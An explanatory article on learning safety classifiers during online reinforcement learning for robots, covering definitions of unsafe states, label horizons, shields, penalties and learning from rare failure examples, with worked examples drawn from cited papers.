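# Learning to tell safe from unsafe states during online reinforcement learning, and why it often fails

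## What a safety classifier does during reinforcement learning

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program, called the agent, learns how to act by trial and error. Engineers use it to train controllers for robots, vehicles and industrial plants, mostly in simulation but sometimes on the machine itself. Some errors on a real machine are expensive, so engineers may train a second model, called a safety classifier, alongside the agent. The classifier uses the agent's experience to predict which situations lead to failure, and its predictions help keep the agent out of those situations while it is still learning.

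When a four-legged robot learns to walk, its sensors measure its *state* (joint angles, speeds and body tilt) many times a second. The robot responds to each state with an *action*, here a set of motor commands. The rule that turns states into actions is the *policy*, nowadays usually a neural network. After each action the robot receives a *reward*, a number defined by the designer, such as the distance covered. Learning means adjusting the policy to increase the sum of future rewards, with later rewards usually counting slightly less than immediate ones. An *episode* runs from a starting position until the robot falls or time runs out. Many algorithms store every step (state, action, reward, next state) in a *replay buffer* and train on random samples from it, so one experience can contribute to many updates.

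A fall that is harmless in simulation can break a real robot, so *SafeExplorer* (Daneshmand, Khadiv and colleagues, 2026) counts falls during training as well as the final reward. It lets a separate recovery controller take over whenever the robot leaves a safe region around upright standing. In simulation, a Unitree Go1 quadruped fell 21 times less often during training than with a standard algorithm, and a simpler runner fell about 255 times less often. But a designer had to specify the safe region by hand, and a working recovery controller had to exist already. A safety classifier is an attempt to learn such a region from data.

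### Three meanings of "unsafe"

In the simplest case, the robot is lying on the ground. This is a *failure state*, a state the agent must never enter, and a tilt sensor is enough to detect it.

A fraction of a second before a robot falls, it may still be upright but pitched too far forward for any motor command to save it. *Safe Value Functions* (Massiani, Heim and colleagues, 2021) describes such states using the viability kernel, a concept from control theory. The kernel is the set of all states from which at least one way of acting avoids failure for ever. In any state outside it, the system has either failed or can no longer avoid failing. *Learning safety critics via a non-contractive binary Bellman operator* (Castellano, Min and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of a car travelling at 100 miles an hour one metre from a wall.

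A state can earn a high reward even when damage is already unavoidable. *Safe Exploration for Reinforcement Learning* (Hans, Schneegaß and colleagues, 2008) describes a small gas-turbine simulation in which more fuel earns more reward but also increases a damaging vibration, the "humming". A reward below −1 counts as damage. At a fuel level of 0.95 and a humming of 3, the turbine earns about 3.3, a very good score. But the fuel level can drop by only 0.05 per step, and the humming keeps growing while the fuel level is above 0.5. Even if the controller cuts fuel at every step, the humming rises to 5.4, 9.2 and then 14.7 according to the paper's equations, and the reward on the third step is about −5.9.

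The remaining meaning depends on who is walking. Put the robot on a wet slope that a skilled walker would cross easily, while this robot, with its half-trained gait, falls four times in ten. Geibel and Wysotzki (2011), in *Risk-Sensitive Reinforcement Learning Applied to Control under Constraints*, which first appeared in 2005, define the risk of a state x under a policy π as a probability:

ρ^π(x) = P(the agent reaches a failure state | it starts in x and follows π)

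The term *unsafe state* can mean a state from which failure is unavoidable or one from which it is likely, and a good deal of confusion in the literature comes from switching between these meanings. Unavoidable failure stays unavoidable under every policy, but when failure is only likely, the risk can change with the policy. For example, a robot walking on a slope is less likely to fall as its gait improves, although the slope has not changed.

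The robot's fall can be observed, but whether it was already unavoidable thirty steps earlier depends on actions the robot did not take, and the record of the episode contains none of those. Recovering from a bad tilt shows that the tilt was survivable, but falling does not show that it was hopeless, because the robot may have responded badly. *Learning a Shield from Catastrophic Action Effects* (Shperberg, Liu and Stone, 2022) illustrates the problem with a chain of states in which every available action leads one step closer to disaster. The last transition looks like the mistake, but the real mistake was the action that led into the chain. Risk under the current policy is easier to estimate because it is a frequency, but measuring a frequency requires many visits to the same state, and a robot with continuous joint angles almost never visits the same state twice. The classifier therefore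 has to generalise from similar states.

A classifier trained on the raw outcomes of the agent's own episodes learns policy-dependent danger, even if its designer intended otherwise, because those outcomes depend on the actions the agent took.

### The training loop

Online training interleaves the robot's learning with the classifier's. Details vary, but one round goes roughly as follows.

1. Act. The sensors report a state, the policy proposes a motor command, and the motors carry it out.
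2. Record. The step goes into the replay buffer, with a mark if the robot fell.
3. Label. After a fall, the training program labels some of the preceding states unsafe, commonly the last few, and treats earlier ones as safe.
4. Update the classifier. The program draws a batch of labelled states and adjusts the network so that its output, a number between 0 and 1, moves towards 1 for the unsafe examples and towards 0 for the safe ones.
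5. Update the policy, using the rewards and, in most designs, the classifier's output.
6. Act again, now with a slightly different policy and a slightly different classifier.

Some methods repeat this loop at every step the robot takes. Castellano and colleagues instead run a batch of episodes, label all of the data, and retrain the network until it reproduces every label. In either case the classifier starts with no examples of failure, and unless someone supplies data from elsewhere, it gets its first one only when the robot actually falls. Ordinary classification uses a fixed data set, but here a change in the classifier changes where the robot walks and therefore which examples it collects next.

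### Three uses for the output

The mildest way to use the classifier is to subtract a penalty from the reward. The agent learns from r − λF(s′) instead of the reward r, where F(s′) is the classifier's output for the next state and λ is a weight the designer picks. Lipton, Azizzadenesheli and colleagues (2018) use this penalty in their intrinsic fear method, described in *Combating Reinforcement Learning's Sisyphean Curse with Intrinsic Fear*. The robot loses reward for leaning dangerously, before it falls. This makes it less likely to lean after the next updates but doesn't prevent it from leaning.

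A *shield* intervenes immediately. In Shperberg and colleagues' version, a function S(s, a) equals 1 for permitted actions and 0 for forbidden ones. The agent samples from the permitted actions with their relative probabilities unchanged, and a default policy takes over if none is left. This works when there are few actions to choose from, but motor commands are continuous, so the shield has to substitute another command. Rahman, Liu and Alqahtani, in *Adversarial Behavior Exclusion for Safe Reinforcement Learning*, switch to a separate safety policy for any step where the estimated danger exceeds a threshold. In *Safe Reinforcement Learning with Receding-Horizon Safety Critic and Differentiable Action Shields* (2026), the filter changes the command only as much as needed to make it acceptable under the learned safety estimate.

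How much a shield helps depends on how good its classifier already is. In the driving experiments in *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Probabilistic Option Shielding* (2026), an agent with a safety model trained beforehand committed almost no violations on the larger map. When the agent had to learn the model online, its cumulative violations were still 87% and 83% below those of the two baselines that also solved the task consistently, but they were no longer close to zero. The remaining violations presumably occurred because the agent was still learning the model.

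Shields also have side effects. Rahman and colleagues warn of deadlock, in which the safety policy pulls the agent back, the task policy returns it to the same spot, and the two alternate without end. A subtler problem, according to Daneshmand and colleagues, is that the recorded steps come from a mix of two policies when another controller acts part of the time. Algorithms designed for data from the policy they are improving then compute a biased update.

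The remaining option is to constrain the policy update. Geibel and Wysotzki look for the policy with the highest return among those whose risk stays below a user-set limit ω. Later methods mostly handle this with a Lagrange multiplier, a penalty weight that rises while the estimated risk is above the limit and falls while it is below. This doesn't forbid any individual action, and the agent may break the limit often before the weight settles and may still break it afterwards. Yun, Li and Azizan (2026), in *Provably Safe, Yet Scalable Reinforcement Learning*, tested two well-known constraint methods on a lane-keeping task and found that the finished policies stayed within the lane limits in 30.0% and 64.2% of episodes. Both methods limit an accumulated cost rather than a classifier's output, so these results are evidence about the constraint mechanism more than about safety classifiers.

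### Why a large penalty for falling is not enough

A simpler alternative to a safety classifier is to subtract a large penalty, say a thousand points, for every fall and let the agent learn to avoid falling. This idea has better support than its reputation suggests. Massiani and colleagues prove that, for deterministic systems and under mild assumptions, there is always a finite penalty that makes the optimal policy avoid failure wherever that is possible, and that any larger penalty also works. They also cite a benchmark in which simple penalties did better than a constrained algorithm.

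But the theorem is about the optimal policy, which the robot still has to learn, and the robot receives the penalty only when it falls. Massiani and colleagues note that with approximate, numerical learning, a very large penalty can spoil exploration or make the problem ill-conditioned. A small one may not outweigh the task reward. In the lane-keeping task of Yun and colleagues, where the reference path leaves the permitted lane by design, a low penalty produced policies that were safe in 1.8% of episodes. A high penalty raised that to 100%, but with a lateral tracking error of 1.11 metres, about twice the 0.53 metres of the best fully safe method. For a quadrotor flying a loop under a ceiling, 47.3% of episodes were safe at the low penalty and 99.9% at the high one, again with about twice the best method's position error.

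Lipton and colleagues observe that once the replay buffer has discarded old crashes, the penalty attached to them no longer influences the network, and the agent can gradually return to the same mistake.

Geibel and Wysotzki raise a different objection, that a penalty leaves the size of the risk unknown. An operator who can accept a 1% chance of a burst tank cannot tell whether a policy trained on a mixture of yield and penalties stays within that limit. However, Geibel and Wysotzki show that when return and risk use the same discounting, weighing one against the other gives the same optimal policies as adding a suitable negative reward for failure. A separate risk estimate adds a number that an operator can compare with a limit and that a shield can check before the agent acts, but the agent still has to fail in order to learn it.

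### Missed dangers and false alarms

A shield decides whether to intervene by comparing the classifier's output with a threshold. This can lead to two kinds of error. A *missed danger* is an unsafe state that the classifier calls safe, so the shield doesn't intervene and the robot topples. A *false alarm* is a safe state that the classifier calls unsafe, so the robot turns back from ground it could have crossed and learns nothing about it. Lowering the threshold reduces missed dangers but increases false alarms. *Neural State Classification for Hybrid Systems* (2018) treats missed dangers as the most serious errors and recommends tuning the threshold as a simple way to reduce them.

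"False positive" and "false negative" can refer to opposite errors depending on which class counts as positive, so readers need to know the positive class to interpret a low false positive rate. In *Neural State Classification for Hybrid Systems*, a "positive" is a state that leads to a violation, so a missed danger is a false negative. Shperberg and colleagues likewise use "false positive" for a safe action that the shield treats as catastrophic. *Safe Offline Reinforcement Learning using Behavior Regularisation and Latent Feasibility Guidance* (Keswani, Kumar and colleagues, 2026) sorts states into feasible ones, from which some policy can avoid every future violation, and infeasible ones. If "feasible" is the positive class in such a scheme, a false positive is an unsafe state classified as safe.

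### The first risk estimates

Geibel and Wysotzki began with a grid of 36 squares, 11 of them failure states along two edges, and an agent that moved in the wrong direction 21% of the time. A table stored a risk estimate for each action in each square. Their algorithm first learned the least risky policy, then gradually increased the weight on reward until the risk of some square crossed the limit of 0.13. Ignoring risk would have raised the average value from 0.442 to 0.46 but pushed two more squares over the limit. They then used small neural networks instead of a table to control the outflow of a simulated chemical tank. When the tank level had to stay within bounds with 90% probability, the learned controller's squared deviation from the ideal outflow averaged 0.02, compared with 0.0484 for an earlier analytical method.

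Hans and colleagues aimed to avoid damage during learning as well as after it. Their *safety function* estimates the lowest reward that would follow if the agent tried an action once and then switched to a cautious backup policy. The agent may try the action if that estimate is above the damage threshold. It starts from a safe point and explores outwards in this way. In both of their turbine experiments, the agent explored most of the safely reachable area without causing damage. In one, the backup policy came from only 324 recorded steps and was weaker, so the safety function gave false alarms from the start, rejecting actions earlier than necessary, and the agent explored a smaller area.

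Both systems were tiny by present standards, and the turbine has only two variables. *Safe Exploration of State and Action Spaces in Reinforcement Learning* (2014) makes a more basic objection to the 2005 method: the agent must visit failure states repeatedly, crashing cars and helicopters, before it has a usable estimate of risk. Researchers began using deep networks in 2016, first for intrinsic fear and later for safety critics, which assess the risk of a state and an action together and learn partly from their own predictions. Deep networks made it possible to work with camera images and many-jointed robots, but they did not remove the need for repeated failures.

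When a robot is learning to walk, a fall does not show which earlier states should be labeled "unsafe". Some dangers begin long before any sensor detects them. As the robot improves, it falls less often, and the data from its old falls come from a gait it no longer uses. Because the robot avoids states the classifier labels unsafe, it runs into the dangers the classifier missed but gathers little of the data that would correct false alarms. Data from other sources can reduce the number of falls the classifier needs to learn from, provided they resemble the situations the robot will meet.

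## Deciding which past states to label unsafe

A fall doesn't show when the danger began, so the training program labels the states before it by rule. The usual rule marks every state within a fixed number of steps H before a failure as unsafe and every other state as safe. H is the *label horizon*, which Lipton and colleagues call the fear radius. In this section, an unsafe state is one from which no action can prevent failure, unless the text says that failure is only likely.

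### A chain with no way out

In Shperberg and colleagues' chain of states, every action leads to the next state, from s₁ through to the failure state sₙ, so the mistake was entering the chain. Suppose the chain has ten states and comes after a junction, where turning left leads to safety and turning right leads to s₁. The agent walks down a long, harmless corridor to the junction, turns right, and fails ten steps later.

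With a label horizon of 3, the program marks s₇, s₈ and s₉ unsafe and s₁ to s₆ safe, so six dangerous states are labeled safe in the training data. A shield trained on these labels first intervenes at s₇, where the only alternative action also leads to s₈, so the classifier could reproduce its labels perfectly without preventing any failures.

A horizon of 20 labels the whole chain unsafe, but it also mislabels the junction and the last ten steps of the corridor, which adds eleven false alarms. The shield now turns the agent back before it reaches the junction, so the agent never learns that the left turn is safe.

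A horizon of 9 would be right here, but nobody knows the length of the chain in advance. Another trap in the same building might have only three states where failure is unavoidable, and the same horizon would then wrongly label six safe states as unsafe. Labelling pairs of states and actions helps a little, because turning right at the junction can then be unsafe while turning left is safe. It doesn't help in the corridor, where walking on was harmless even though the record ends in a failure. Shperberg and colleagues add that in a random environment the same action may lead to catastrophe only occasionally.

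On a physical machine, the length of the chain often has a physical cause. Thomas, Luo and Ma (2022), in *Safe Reinforcement Learning by Imagining the Near Future*, give the example of a car approaching a pedestrian, where the driver never needs to look further ahead than the time the car takes to stop. More generally, they assume that once failure is unavoidable, it happens within a fixed number of steps, H*, whatever the agent does.

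In a deterministic system, this assumption means that every "safe" label is correct if the horizon is at least H*, because an agent that is still unharmed H* steps after a state could have avoided failure from that state. An "unsafe" label can still be wrong, since a driver who could have braked but didn't may also crash within H* steps. Lengthening the horizon up to H* therefore reduces the number of unsafe states labeled safe but increases the number of safe states labeled unsafe. Beyond H*, lengthening it only adds errors of the second kind.

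### Searching for the point of no return

Shperberg and colleagues avoid choosing a horizon by assuming that some other process identifies the mistake. If the agent learns in a simulator, a program could step back through each failed episode until it finds the action that made failure unavoidable. If failures are rare enough, experts could analyse them one by one, as they do after aviation accidents.

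A search of this kind doesn't have to examine every step. *When to Ask for Help* (Xie, Tajwar and colleagues, 2022) studies irreversible states, which a robot cannot leave without outside help, such as those after it has knocked an object off the table. Every state after an irreversible one is also irreversible, so an episode has at most one boundary between reversible and irreversible states, and a binary search can find it. The program asks a supervisor about the middle state, uses the answer to label half of the states, and repeats the process on the other half. An episode of 500 steps needs about nine answers. In a maze task, 3,260 answers were enough to label all 200,000 visited states, and in a running task about 8,700 were enough to label 3 million.

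Once failure is unavoidable, it stays unavoidable, so these states have the same ordering and the same search would work for them. Risk under the current policy doesn't have this ordering, because a robot can stumble into a posture that usually ends in a fall and then recover.

It is hard to find a supervisor who knows the right labels. Anyone can see that a mug is on the floor, but to decide whether a robot leaning at 25 degrees could still have recovered, someone would have to try out motor commands from that exact state. Even if all of them failed, a better recovery controller might have saved the robot. Correct labels also don't guarantee a correct classifier. In the maze, the classifier of Xie and colleagues marked everything away from the route to the goal as irreversible, including places the agent could have left. They regard this as an advantage because it leaves the agent less to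 explore, but it would be a handicap if the goal moved.

### Labels that go out of date

Most methods have no such supervisor, so their labels reflect the policy the agent followed at the time. Suppose a half-trained agent turns right at the junction four times in ten. Failure from the junction is then fairly likely, and a method with a long horizon will often label it unsafe. A few thousand updates later, the agent always turns left and the junction is harmless, but the old labels are still in the replay buffer.

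*Cone-Constrained Safe Policy Learning With Finite-Step Improvement Guarantees* (2026) includes this dependence by defining a separate feasible set for each policy. A state belongs to the set only if an agent following that policy keeps satisfying the constraints from there on. *On the Equilibrium between Feasible Zone and Uncertain Model in Safe Exploration* (2026) contrasts the zone feasible under one policy with the maximum feasible zone, which belongs to the best policy available. It computes both from the smallest number of steps to a violation, assuming the worst transition that an uncertain model of the environment allows.

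A classifier trained on a clumsy agent's falls learns to treat as safe only the states that agent could recover from. As the agent improves, the classifier raises false alarms in states the agent can now handle. The classifier can also miss dangers if the agent loses a skill during training, because states the agent once survived become dangerous but keep their old "safe" labels.

*FAITH* (2026), a method for robots with many joints, uses a safety critic to estimate risk without relying on the task policy. To evaluate the next state, the critic uses the action that a separate backup policy, trained to choose low-harm actions, would take there. The estimate is therefore closer to measuring whether the agent could still save itself than whether it usually fell. It is only as good as the backup policy, and the paper describes it as a practical estimate rather than a formal certificate because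 discounting and approximation errors both distort it.

### Half a second before a fall

In *Safe Reinforcement Learning with Receding-Horizon Safety Critic and Differentiable Action Shields*, Siwei Ju, Jan Peters and Oleg Arenz keep the fixed horizon but try to reduce the errors it causes. They train a classifier for a simulated Unitree Go2 quadruped. They label a state 1 (safe) if the episode doesn't end in a failure within the next H steps and 0 (unsafe) if it does.

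They assume that an "unsafe" label is more trustworthy when the fall is close. A state n steps before the fall therefore counts in the training loss with the weight

w = γⁿ

where γ is 0.95 in their settings. One step before the fall the weight is 0.95, ten steps before it is 0.60, and 25 steps before it is 0.28. "Safe" labels always have weight 1.

This weighting moves the classifier's boundary closer to the fall. If a posture occurs equally often 25 steps before a fall and in episodes with no fall, the classifier would learn without weights that it is safe with probability 0.5. With them, it learns 1/(1 + 0.28), or about 0.78. Four fifths of each training batch comes from a separate buffer of unsafe steps, which has the opposite effect.

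A second term in the loss, the consistency loss, deals with the sharp edge of the horizon. The labels alone would have the output drop from 1 to 0 exactly H steps before the fall, a moment at which nothing in particular happens to the robot. For states labelled safe, Ju and colleagues therefore penalise the network unless

h(next state) − h(state) + 0.5 · (h(state) − 0.5) ≥ 0

where h is the classifier's output and 0.5 is the threshold for intervening. In one step, the output may fall by at most half of its margin above the threshold. From 0.9 it may fall to 0.7 without penalty, but not to 0.6. States labelled unsafe have a mirror-image term. According to the text its purpose is to make the output keep falling, but the printed formula only penalises rises of more than half the gap to the threshold. The shield needs a gradual output because it works out from the slope which way to change the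 motor command.

Finally, the program trains five such classifiers and averages the most pessimistic 40% of their outputs, in effect the lowest two.

Ju and colleagues trained the robot on flat ground and tested it on flat and uneven ground, with random errors in its motor commands or with sudden pushes. They compared their method with a standard learning algorithm, and with the same algorithm plus a learned safety filter that looks only one step ahead. The standard policy's success rate fell sharply even when command errors were infrequent. The policy with the new critic had the highest success rate at nearly every level of disturbance, and under command errors it outperformed the standard policy by more on uneven ground than on flat ground. The complete system also includes the shield and a training term that teaches the policy to anticipate the shield, so these results don't show how much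 the labels contributed.

A test with horizons of 1, 10, 25 and 50 steps comes closer to isolating the effect of the labels. A horizon of 25 steps (half a second) gave the most consistent results. With a horizon of 1, the robot fell more often under strong disturbances. With 50, it earned less reward and in some conditions also fell more often, because the shield intervened too much. Ju and colleagues attribute this to noisier labels and to overfitting. That fits the picture of the corridor, because a trotting robot is usually still fine a full second before it falls. The best horizon presumably depends on the machine. Even for this robot the value is unclear, since the paper's list of settings gives H as 5.

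### Leaving out the doubtful states

Another way to handle unreliable labels is to discard them. *SafeFall* (2025) describes a fall predictor for humanoid robots. The predictor's training program divides each recorded fall into safe, ambiguous and falling parts, and the ambiguous part does not affect the updates to the predictor's network. When the predictor detects a fall, a second policy takes over and tries to land the robot without breaking its motors.

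Ju and colleagues rebuilt this predictor for their quadruped, labeling the first two thirds of an episode as safe and the last tenth of a second as falling. In a ten-second episode, that leaves more than three seconds unlabeled. They then compared the two predictors on robots that were pushed.

| | Ground | Receding-horizon critic | SafeFall predictor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Missed dangers | flat | 8.0% | 16.8% |
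| | uneven | 17.6% | 24.8% |
| False alarms | flat | 7.4% | 1.6% |
| | uneven | 6.1% | 1.3% |
| Average warning before a fall | flat | 30.0 steps | 12.1 steps |
| | uneven | 24.8 steps | 16.8 steps |

The receding-horizon critic missed fewer dangers (which the paper calls "false positives") and gave about 0.6 seconds of warning on flat ground, compared with 0.24 for the other predictor, but it raised between four and five times as many false alarms. For a shield that corrects a stride, the extra warning is probably worth the false alarms. SafeFall's predictor is used to brace for a fall, which takes only a few tenths of a second, and a false alarm makes a robot drop to the ground when it wasn't about to fall. When each predictor controlled a shield, the two did about equally well under command errors, and the receding-horizon critic did better under pushes.

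Error rates this low would imply an accuracy of at least 74%, but the same table gives accuracies between 55% and 62% for both predictors, so at least one set of numbers must be described incorrectly. The warnings also came an average of 30 steps before a fall, which is longer than the recommended label horizon of 25 steps, so many of them were false alarms by the critic's own training labels.

Evidence from robot arms suggests that the unsafe label should reach much further back from the failure. *Failure Prediction and Classification in Vision-Language-Action Models Via Calibrated Latent Probing* (2026) studies models that turn camera images and written instructions into arm movements. In nearly every setting, its failure predictor worked best, or about as well as with the best alternative, when every step before the failure was labeled positive. On one benchmark, the alternatives, which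 included labeling a short window before the failure, reduced the detection score by 24% to 50% on average.

If "unsafe" means that failure was unavoidable, many of those labels must be wrong, since an arm that drops a cup was not bound to drop it from its first movement. The labels are still useful for recognising that an episode is going badly, but an agent that avoided every state labelled this way would never begin the task.

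### Why "safe" is also a doubtful label

A "safe" label means that no failure followed within H steps. The failure may have come at step H + 1, or the episode may have reached its time limit first. If a shield stepped in, the outcome reflects how well the shield works more than how safe the state was. *Safe Reinforcement Learning with Contrastive Risk Prediction* (Zhang and Guo, 2022) counts a state-action pair as safe only if it never leads to failure, a stricter standard that no finite record can show has been met.

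Their solution uses no safe examples. The program keeps one collection of state-action pairs from trajectories that ended in failure and another of pairs drawn at random from all trajectories. The classifier F learns to tell which collection a pair came from, so nobody has to decide whether a random pair was safe.

The risk can then be calculated from F. Let y = 1 mean that a trajectory leads to failure. By Bayes' rule, the risk of a state s and action a is

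R = p(y = 1 | s, a) = p(s, a | y = 1) · p(y = 1) / p(s, a)

If the failed examples enter the training loss with the weight p(y = 1), the best possible classifier outputs

F = p(s, a | y = 1) · p(y = 1) / [p(s, a | y = 1) · p(y = 1) + p(s, a)]

Dividing the top and bottom of this fraction by p(s, a) gives F = R/(R + 1), and therefore

R = F / (1 − F)

Since R is a probability and cannot exceed 1, F cannot exceed 0.5, and Zhang and Guo scale the network's output to that range.

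Suppose that 10% of trajectories fail, and that one kind of stumble makes up 2% of the steps in failed trajectories but only 0.4% of all steps. Its risk is 0.02 × 0.1 / 0.004, or 50%, and the classifier should output one third. The starting posture is equally common in failed trajectories and in general, so its risk is 10%, the overall failure rate. A horizon rule would have to label that posture either safe or unsafe. R is still the risk under the policies that produced the data, so it goes out of date like any other label that depends on them.

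The published algorithm is cruder than the derivation. It stores only the last pair before each failure as a failed example, so its label horizon is one step. Any earlier warning has to come from the network's tendency to give similar states similar outputs. The weighting also matters, because if the program drew equal numbers from both collections without correcting for it, the stumble's ratio would be 5 instead of 0.5, which the cap would turn into a prediction of certain failure.

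Zhang and Guo use R as a penalty on the reward and end an episode early once R exceeds 0.9. They calculate the required penalty by assuming that risk rises linearly along a failed trajectory, but in the chain, risk jumps to 1 at the first state.

On four simulated robots, Zhang and Guo's agent reached high rewards with far fewer failures than two methods that constrain the policy update. The method of Thomas and colleagues, which learns a model of the robot's dynamics and plans ten steps ahead, did slightly better on two robots and worse on the other two. Zhang and Guo report that where their agent did worse, it needed more early failures before its predictions became useful. The small differences mean little because there were only three runs per robot.

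### One label for a whole trajectory

Sometimes the training program has no record of which step went wrong. A passenger may only be able to say that a drive was reckless, or an episode may count as unsafe because many small violations together exceeded a limit. The aim is then to find the steps at which violations occurred, so in the next few paragraphs "unsafe step" means a step at which a violation occurs, whatever it leads to later.

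The simplest approach is to give every step the label of its trajectory. Chirra, Varakantham and Paruchuri, in *Safety through feedback in Constrained RL*, show what this does. An evaluator marks a segment of a trajectory unsafe if it contains at least one unsafe step. In principle one could fit the probability that all steps are safe, which is the product of the probabilities for the single steps. But over a thousand steps such a product collapses towards zero (0.99 multiplied by itself a thousand times is about 0.00004), and training becomes unstable. So they copy the label to every step and train an ordinary classifier. With enough data it converges to

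p(safe) = d_g / (d_g + d_b)

where d_g is how often the state-action pair occurs in segments marked safe and d_b how often it occurs in segments marked unsafe.

A truly unsafe pair never occurs in a safe segment, so the classifier labels it correctly. But it mislabels a harmless pair as unsafe if the pair occurs more often in unsafe segments than in safe ones. For example, if 100 segments all pass through the same doorway and 60 of them are unsafe, the doorway has a 0.4 probability of being safe, and the classifier labels it unsafe. Chirra and colleagues prove that with enough data all errors are of this kind, and that only one-step segments are guaranteed to remove them. Early in training, when most episodes go wrong, even the starting position would be wrongly labeled unsafe. In their driving tasks, the untrained policy was so unsafe that long segments would all have had the same label,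 so they switched to one-step feedback.

In seven of eleven benchmark tasks, their agent earned at least 80% of the reward that an algorithm with access to the true costs earned in its best run. In one task where the over-labelling was pronounced, they raised the permitted cost to compensate, and the reward improved. They had to choose the size of the increase by trial and error, and a large enough increase would void the safety guarantee.

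Copying each trajectory's label to all its states can work surprisingly well when dangerous and harmless states look very different. *Certified Safety Curation* (2026) uses this method to select safe trajectories from a fixed data set. Labels for 200 trajectories of a thousand steps each give about 200,000 labelled states. Using a hundredth as many states per trajectory only raised the share of unsafe trajectories in the selection from 29% to 35%. Replacing the yes-or-no label with the exact cost of each trajectory didn't help. The paper attributes these results to a few features that differ strongly between safe and unsafe trajectories in these tasks and carry almost all the information. The method loses this advantage when dangerous and harmless states look alike.

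Low and Kumar (2025), in *TRACES*, return to the product and make it workable. At each step, a network that summarises everything so far estimates the probability that the trajectory is still within its safety limit. The score of a step is the ratio of the new estimate to the previous one:

score(t) = P(safe up to t) / P(safe up to t − 1)

If the estimates run 0.98, 0.97, 0.30, 0.29, the second score is 0.99, the third 0.31 and the fourth 0.97, so the third step accounts for nearly all of the drop. Multiplying the scores gives the final estimate, so the network can learn from trajectory labels alone. The policy update uses the sum of the scores' logarithms to avoid vanishing products. The method, called TraCeS, restricts every score to at most 1, so that later good behaviour cannot cancel a past violation.

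Low and Kumar tested TraCeS on twelve simulated tasks in which a trajectory was unsafe if it contained more than 25 violations. The network was given neither the limit nor the definition of a violation. The finished policies averaged 11.3 to 24.7 violations, within the limit on every task. An algorithm given both exceeded the limit on five tasks, though it often earned more reward, for example 3,008 against TraCeS's 2,373 for a running robot. A simpler model that estimated a cost for each step and one overall limit failed on about half the tasks. Low and Kumar point out that adding the same constant to the limit and to the summed costs leaves every prediction unchanged, so trajectory labels cannot determine either value.

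Their comparison also included the method of Chirra and colleagues. On several tasks its policies stayed far below the limit, averaging 1.6 violations on one and 0.3 on another, which is what over-labelling would produce. But on one of the driving tasks they averaged 33.8 violations, with very large differences between runs.

Low and Kumar first trained the TraCeS network on existing data until it was about 95% accurate, then kept retraining it on new trajectories as the policy changed. This took roughly 2,600 to 8,800 labelled trajectories per task. A script supplied the labels, and few human supervisors would have the patience to provide that many.

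They also checked how the network distributed blame across steps. It assigned little to stretches without violations and most to the five steps after the 25th violation, which brought the trajectory to its limit. This is sensible given the labels, since by them the trajectory stopped being safe at that point. But in the chain of Shperberg and colleagues, that point is the arrival at the last state, so the scores would not blame the wrong turn at the junction.

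To trace a failure back to the junction, the network has to predict how the trajectory will end. Gelo, Nangue Tasse and colleagues (2026), in *Redistribution-based Cost Inference Improves Sparse Safe Offline RL*, train a network to make this prediction from the steps seen so far, and define the cost of each step as the change in the prediction. If four in ten agents turn right at the junction, the predicted chance of failure is 0.4 before the turn and 1 after it, so turning right receives a cost of 0.6 and the forced steps through the chain receive none. A correction at the last step makes the costs of each trajectory add up to its true label. A poor prediction therefore assigns costs to the wrong steps but doesn't change the total cost of any policy.

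Gelo and colleagues tested this on fixed data sets of 5,000 episodes, one of highway driving and one of a robot arm reaching past a hazard. The only safety information was the step at which a supervisor would have stopped the episode. Violations fell to about a fifth. In the highway data, a critic trained on the stop signals alone estimated high danger only at the stopping point, and one trained with a classifier's labels did so only just before it. With the redistributed costs, the estimated danger rose gradually as the car approached other traffic.

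Gelo and colleagues acknowledge that the changes in prediction reflect correlation. These changes identify risky situations rather than the actions that cause harm. If reckless drivers tend to use the left lane, moving into it will raise the predicted chance of a crash, and that step will receive part of the blame.

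## Learning from very few unsafe examples

Even with correct labels, a safety classifier has few unsafe states to learn from, because a robot that walks reasonably well is rarely in danger. In this section, an unsafe state is one from which failure is likely, except where a study defines it differently. The *base rate* is the share of visited states that are unsafe, and most examples use a base rate of 1 in 1,000.

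### Why accuracy misleads

At that base rate, a classifier that outputs "safe" for every state is 99.9% accurate and never prevents a fall.

A better classifier might catch 95% of the unsafe states and raise false alarms in 2% of the safe ones. Over a million states, that gives:

| | Unsafe states | Safe states |
|---|---|---|
| Alarm | 950 | 19,980 |
| No alarm | 50 | 979,020 |

This classifier is only 98.0% accurate, which is less accurate than the useless one. It also raises 19,980 false alarms and only 950 true ones. A robot that chooses an action 50 times a second passes through a million states in about five and a half hours, so its shield would intervene needlessly about once a second on average.

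Catching more dangers hardly changes the share of alarms that are true. If the classifier caught all 1,000, that share would rise from 4.5% to 4.8%. For half of the alarms to be true, the false-alarm rate would have to drop below 0.1%. *The First Positive* (2022) gives a medical example. If 1 person in 250,000 has a condition and the test wrongly flags 1 healthy person in 13,000, only 4.9% of positive results are correct. If the test also misses a tenth of the real cases, the figure drops only to 4.5%.

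Studies of rare dangers therefore tend to report *recall*, the share of dangers caught, and *precision*, the share of alarms that are true. The F1 score combines them as 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall), and it is low if either is low. The classifier in the table has an F1 score of 0.087.

### What a rare example does to the network

Most classifiers learn by minimising the cross-entropy loss. For an output q and a label y, which is 1 for unsafe and 0 for safe, the loss is

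loss = −y ln q − (1 − y) ln(1 − q)

The network computes a raw score and then maps it to a value q between 0 and 1. The slope of the loss with respect to the raw score is q − y, so each example pushes the score in proportion to its error.

An untrained network outputs about 0.5 for every state. In a batch of 999 safe examples and one unsafe example, each safe example pushes the output down with a strength of 0.5, and the unsafe one pushes it up with the same strength. The output falls everywhere until it reaches about 0.001, where 999 pushes of 0.001 balance one push of 0.999. By then the average loss has dropped about 99%, from 0.693 to 0.008, but the network has learned only that unsafe states are rare.

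Learning which states are dangerous can remove only the last 1%. The unsafe example has a strong effect on training at this stage, but it is rarely drawn. If the program draws batches of 256 states at random, about 77% of the batches contain no unsafe state.

A large network that trains for long enough can still fit its few unsafe examples. But thirty falls may not cover all the ways a robot can fall, and rebalancing the data doesn't help with that because it only changes how much each existing example counts.

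### What a clean record proves

If the robot completes n independent episodes without a fall, its failure rate per episode is below about 3/n with 95% confidence. This is called the rule of three. A robot with failure rate p has a (1 − p)ⁿ chance of completing n episodes without a fall, and this chance is 5% when p is roughly 3/n, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3. *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred* (Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues, 1995) recommends the rule to surgeons who report a series of operations without complications, provided that n is above 30.

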